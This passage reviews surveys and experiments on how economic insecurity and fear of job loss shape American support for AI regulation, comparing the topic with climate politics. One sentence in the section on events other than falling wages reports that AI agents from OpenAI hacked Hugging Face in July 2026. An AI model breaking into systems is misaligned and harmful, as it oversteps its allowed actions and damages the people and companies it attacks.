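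Income is a more direct measure of insecurity. *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* describes a survey of more than 1,500 workers by the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank. Workers who earned less than $50,000 a year were 8 to 9 percentage points more likely than others to see AI as a threat to their own careers. In a Fox News poll, 54 percent of voters in households with at least $100,000 viewed AI favourably, compared with 43 percent of voters overall. Poorer people therefore seem to like AI less, but these figures don't measure support for rules on AI.

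Much of this fear may also reflect a gloomy outlook more than a person's economic position. Pessimistic beliefs, such as that good jobs are hard to find or that America no longer values hard work, accounted for about 45 percent of the differences in career worries that EIG's analysis could explain. Characteristics such as income, age and party accounted for only about 16 percent. If frightened people turn out to want more regulation, pessimism could be causing both their fear and their support for regulation.

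### Why party differences depend on the question

In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The gap was equally wide in Annenberg's second survey, from June and July 2026, in which 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little. It was much narrower on a question about control. According to the AI Policy Institute, 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans in a sample of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a policy group's polling in which mandatory safety and security standards beat every other approach to advanced AI that voters were offered.

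An off switch is easy to approve of, so this figure is a poor guide to what voters would give up to have one. The wording probably also affects the answers, because saying that the government has done too little means criticising the government in office. Donald Trump opposes slowing AI development, and Republicans may not want to criticise him.

Party loyalties may have changed which voters are worried. In a November 2023 survey by Borwein and colleagues, Americans who expected AI to replace workers were more likely to have voted for Trump in 2020. By 2026, Democrats were more worried than Republicans. The surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is rough, but Trump's return to office is a more obvious explanation than any change in wages. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people in Borwein's study who saw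 AI as a threat favoured policies to delay or stop job losses, while optimists favoured retraining and education. Politicians could build rival programmes around this division.

Americans had not fully polarised over AI by 2026. In a statement from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the political scientist Matt Levendusky called the lack of polarisation striking when Americans were divided on almost everything else.

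### Experiments on demand for AI policy

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why AI had not divided voters in the paper *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. One group read nothing, and the others each read a statement by a fictional politician. The optimistic politician predicted that automation and AI would create jobs and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted that they would destroy jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced one said that either could happen and promised to do both.

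Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions, which matched the statements. Among participants who read no statement, 64 percent wanted intervention and 45 percent would sign a petition. The table shows how the statements changed those shares, in percentage points.

| Answer | Optimistic statement | Balanced statement | Pessimistic statement |
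|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Would sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant effect |

The pessimistic statement made people want politicians to act, but had much less effect on which policies they wanted. Support for regulating technology companies, for redistribution and for education rose by similar small amounts whichever statement people had read. The exception was a tax on robots, which was more popular after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one. Hearing that AI will destroy jobs may therefore increase demand for job protection without particularly increasing demand for safety rules.

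The statements mostly influenced people who had held the opposite view, so optimists and pessimists moved closer together. Among people willing to sign a petition, the optimistic and balanced statements both increased the share who chose the balanced one. Battiston and colleagues think this explains why parties avoided the subject, since a populist party gains little from an issue on which extreme messages make voters more moderate. The problem for mainstream parties was that voters wanted action, but a message about AI did not make them much keener on the policies those parties usually offer.

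This explanation fits 2024 better than 2026. By September 2026, many candidates from both American parties were campaigning against the expansion of AI, according to Claims Journal. AI can evidently become a prominent issue without dividing the parties, if both decide that opposing it is popular.

The experiment is also a weak test of insecurity, because the statements did not change how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs. Participants were reacting to what AI might do to society. When 2,991 of them answered a second survey about two months later, the groups no longer differed in the policies they wanted. The American election and the collapse of the German government happened between the surveys, so news may have hidden a small remaining effect.

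In a March 2024 experiment, Menon and Zhang gave Americans different dates for the arrival of transformative AI. UC Merced reported that only the latest date, 2060, significantly increased worry about losing a job, perhaps because people found it more believable. Support for the proposed policies, which included limits on automation, hardly changed. The nearer dates did not make people noticeably more insecure, so the experiment could not show what policies they would want if they felt that way.

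In an earlier study, *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, published only weeks after ChatGPT's release, Golin and Rauh (2023) asked 4,284 American workers how likely they were to lose their own jobs to automation within ten years. They then told some of the workers the average estimate for their occupation. For example, a driver who had put her own risk at 20 percent might learn that the average estimate among drivers was 50 percent.

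Workers wanted more redistribution after learning that their jobs were at greater risk from automation than they had thought. Learning that the risk was at least 50 percentage points higher than their own estimate raised the average tax rate they wanted by 4 percentage points and more than doubled the basic income they wanted. It also made them more likely to say they would join a union, but not more likely to say they would retrain or change occupation. These results show that workers wanted protection from the consequences of automation, but not whether they wanted to limit the technology itself.

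Some experiments suggest that information about new technology can change people's support for controlling it. In a Spanish study that Haslberger and colleagues describe, information about the risks of new technology increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensating the people it harmed. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment in which workers watched videos of chatbots doing the main task of their occupation. The videos affected their support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. In a 2024 OECD survey, people who feared that AI would replace them were more likely than others to support taxes on robots, but less likely to support retraining.

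Threatened workers often want the government to act, but studies differ on whether they prefer restrictions or money. Their preference may depend on whether they think the government can still prevent job losses. A worker who has just watched a chatbot do her job might want it restricted, while one who believes her whole occupation will disappear anyway might prefer a larger basic income.

### Wanting rules without acting to get them

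Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could imagine self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. He worried about losing his job and about whether people would keep control of AI, but Fortune quotes him as saying, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

People who feel economically insecure may want oversight but do nothing to get it. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, bad news about automation made workers less likely to intend to vote, and good news made them more likely to. Similarly, Granulo et al. found that people became less willing to engage politically after reading that AI would eliminate jobs. In Battiston's survey, a pessimistic statement did not make people less willing to sign a petition, but few followed through. Almost 43 percent of participants said they would sign, and only about 3 percent of the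 sample did so when they received a link at the end of the survey.

Voters who want action on AI also struggle to find anyone they trust to take it. Labow reports that 39 percent of respondents in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either the Democrats or the Republicans to do better. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who distrust these companies have a reason to want public oversight, but that oversight is harder to build when people also distrust politicians.

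Economic insecurity could also make a strong leader more attractive. So far there is little sign that fear of AI alone has this effect, since Baccini's experiment found that offshoring increased support for authoritarian leaders but automation did not. Quinnipiac also found that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about AI systems acting by themselves. Someone who fears human misuse has a reason not to give any leader unchecked control of AI, but may also want a leader powerful enough to stop criminals and foreign governments from using it.

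### Events other than falling wages

Opinion about AI can change quickly while wages stay much the same. The Annenberg centre surveyed nearly all of its panel in both late winter and early summer 2026. Over those four months, the share who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49 to 61 percent. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose only from 65 to 68 percent, which could be due to chance. If a general fear of AI had caused the rise in opposition to data centres, opinion on regulation would probably have changed more. Claims Journal attributes much of the opposition to data centres' effect on electricity prices, which is also an economic worry, but about household bills rather than jobs.

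Security incidents may also affect support for AI oversight. In July 2026, a group of AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic later promised to slow development of the most advanced systems. By late September, 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But about eight in ten voters already preferred careful development in December 2025, and in a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed between March and September.

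If wages fall, researchers will have to separate the effect of lower pay on support for AI oversight from the effects of a hack, an election or rising electricity bills. As in the studies of job loss, they could compare workers whose pay has fallen with similar workers whose pay has not, but they would again miss the effect of any fear that both groups share.

### Materialist values and AI safety

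Inglehart's theory does not clearly predict support for AI oversight, because concerns about AI can be either materialist or postmaterialist. A person worried about AI may want to protect distant strangers or future generations, which resembles postmaterialist concerns. But she may equally want protection from criminals and from attacks on power stations, which is close to the materialist goal of maintaining order. Authoritarian values could also raise or lower support for oversight, since people who prefer strong authority might support firm government control of AI companies but dislike independent regulators who could overrule the government.

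Inglehart found that survival values go along with wanting more emphasis on technology, which suggests that insecurity could weaken support for slowing AI. But people in poor countries may want technology because it has made other countries rich, so this finding is weak evidence about people in a rich country who expect technology to make them poorer.

The American polls break down their results by party and age, not by materialist or authoritarian values. Battiston and colleagues did record whether people favoured hierarchy or equality, but they did so to see whether people with different views reacted differently to the statements. A direct test would include both Inglehart's four-goal question and a choice between AI safety rules and a higher income. It would also have to survey the same people repeatedly as their incomes changed.

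### The comparison with environmental protection

Environmental protection has competed with jobs and pay for political support for decades, so it offers a longer record than AI oversight does. Postmaterialists have been between five and twelve times as likely as materialists to vote for green parties. This gap shows how strongly values can divide voters, but not whether hard times turn people against environmental protection.

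The economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen looked for such an effect in the United States around the 2008 financial crisis. When unemployment rose in a state, its residents searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment", and were less likely to tell pollsters that global warming was happening. Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz later followed one group of Americans from 2008 to 2011. Concern about climate change fell during those years, but people whose own finances or local economies had worsened did not account for the fall. Mildenberger and Leiserowitz thought changing messages from politicians were a more likely cause. As in the British research on job loss, following the same people over time weakened the case for a simple economic explanation.

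The comparison with climate policy fails when AI itself causes the insecurity. A translator who fears losing work to AI has a reason to support limits on it, whereas a coal miner worried about his job has a reason to oppose climate policy, because it might close the mine. If AI lowers wages, support for restricting it could therefore rise, even if recessions do reduce concern about the climate.

The comparison applies better to safety rules that don't protect jobs. A test that stops a model from helping to make weapons will not bring back the translator's clients. She may still approve of it, as most Americans do, but pay less attention to it than to a tax on automation. Politicians could then satisfy her with job protection and leave the most dangerous systems unregulated.

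People who depend on AI for their income have a reason to oppose limits on it. A town that pays for its schools by taxing a data centre has the same reason to oppose a pause in AI development as a mining town has to oppose climate policy. If governments replaced lost wages with payments funded by AI companies, much of the population could have that reason too. Support for slowing AI might then be strongest while people still had jobs to protect, and weaken once they relied on the industry's profits.
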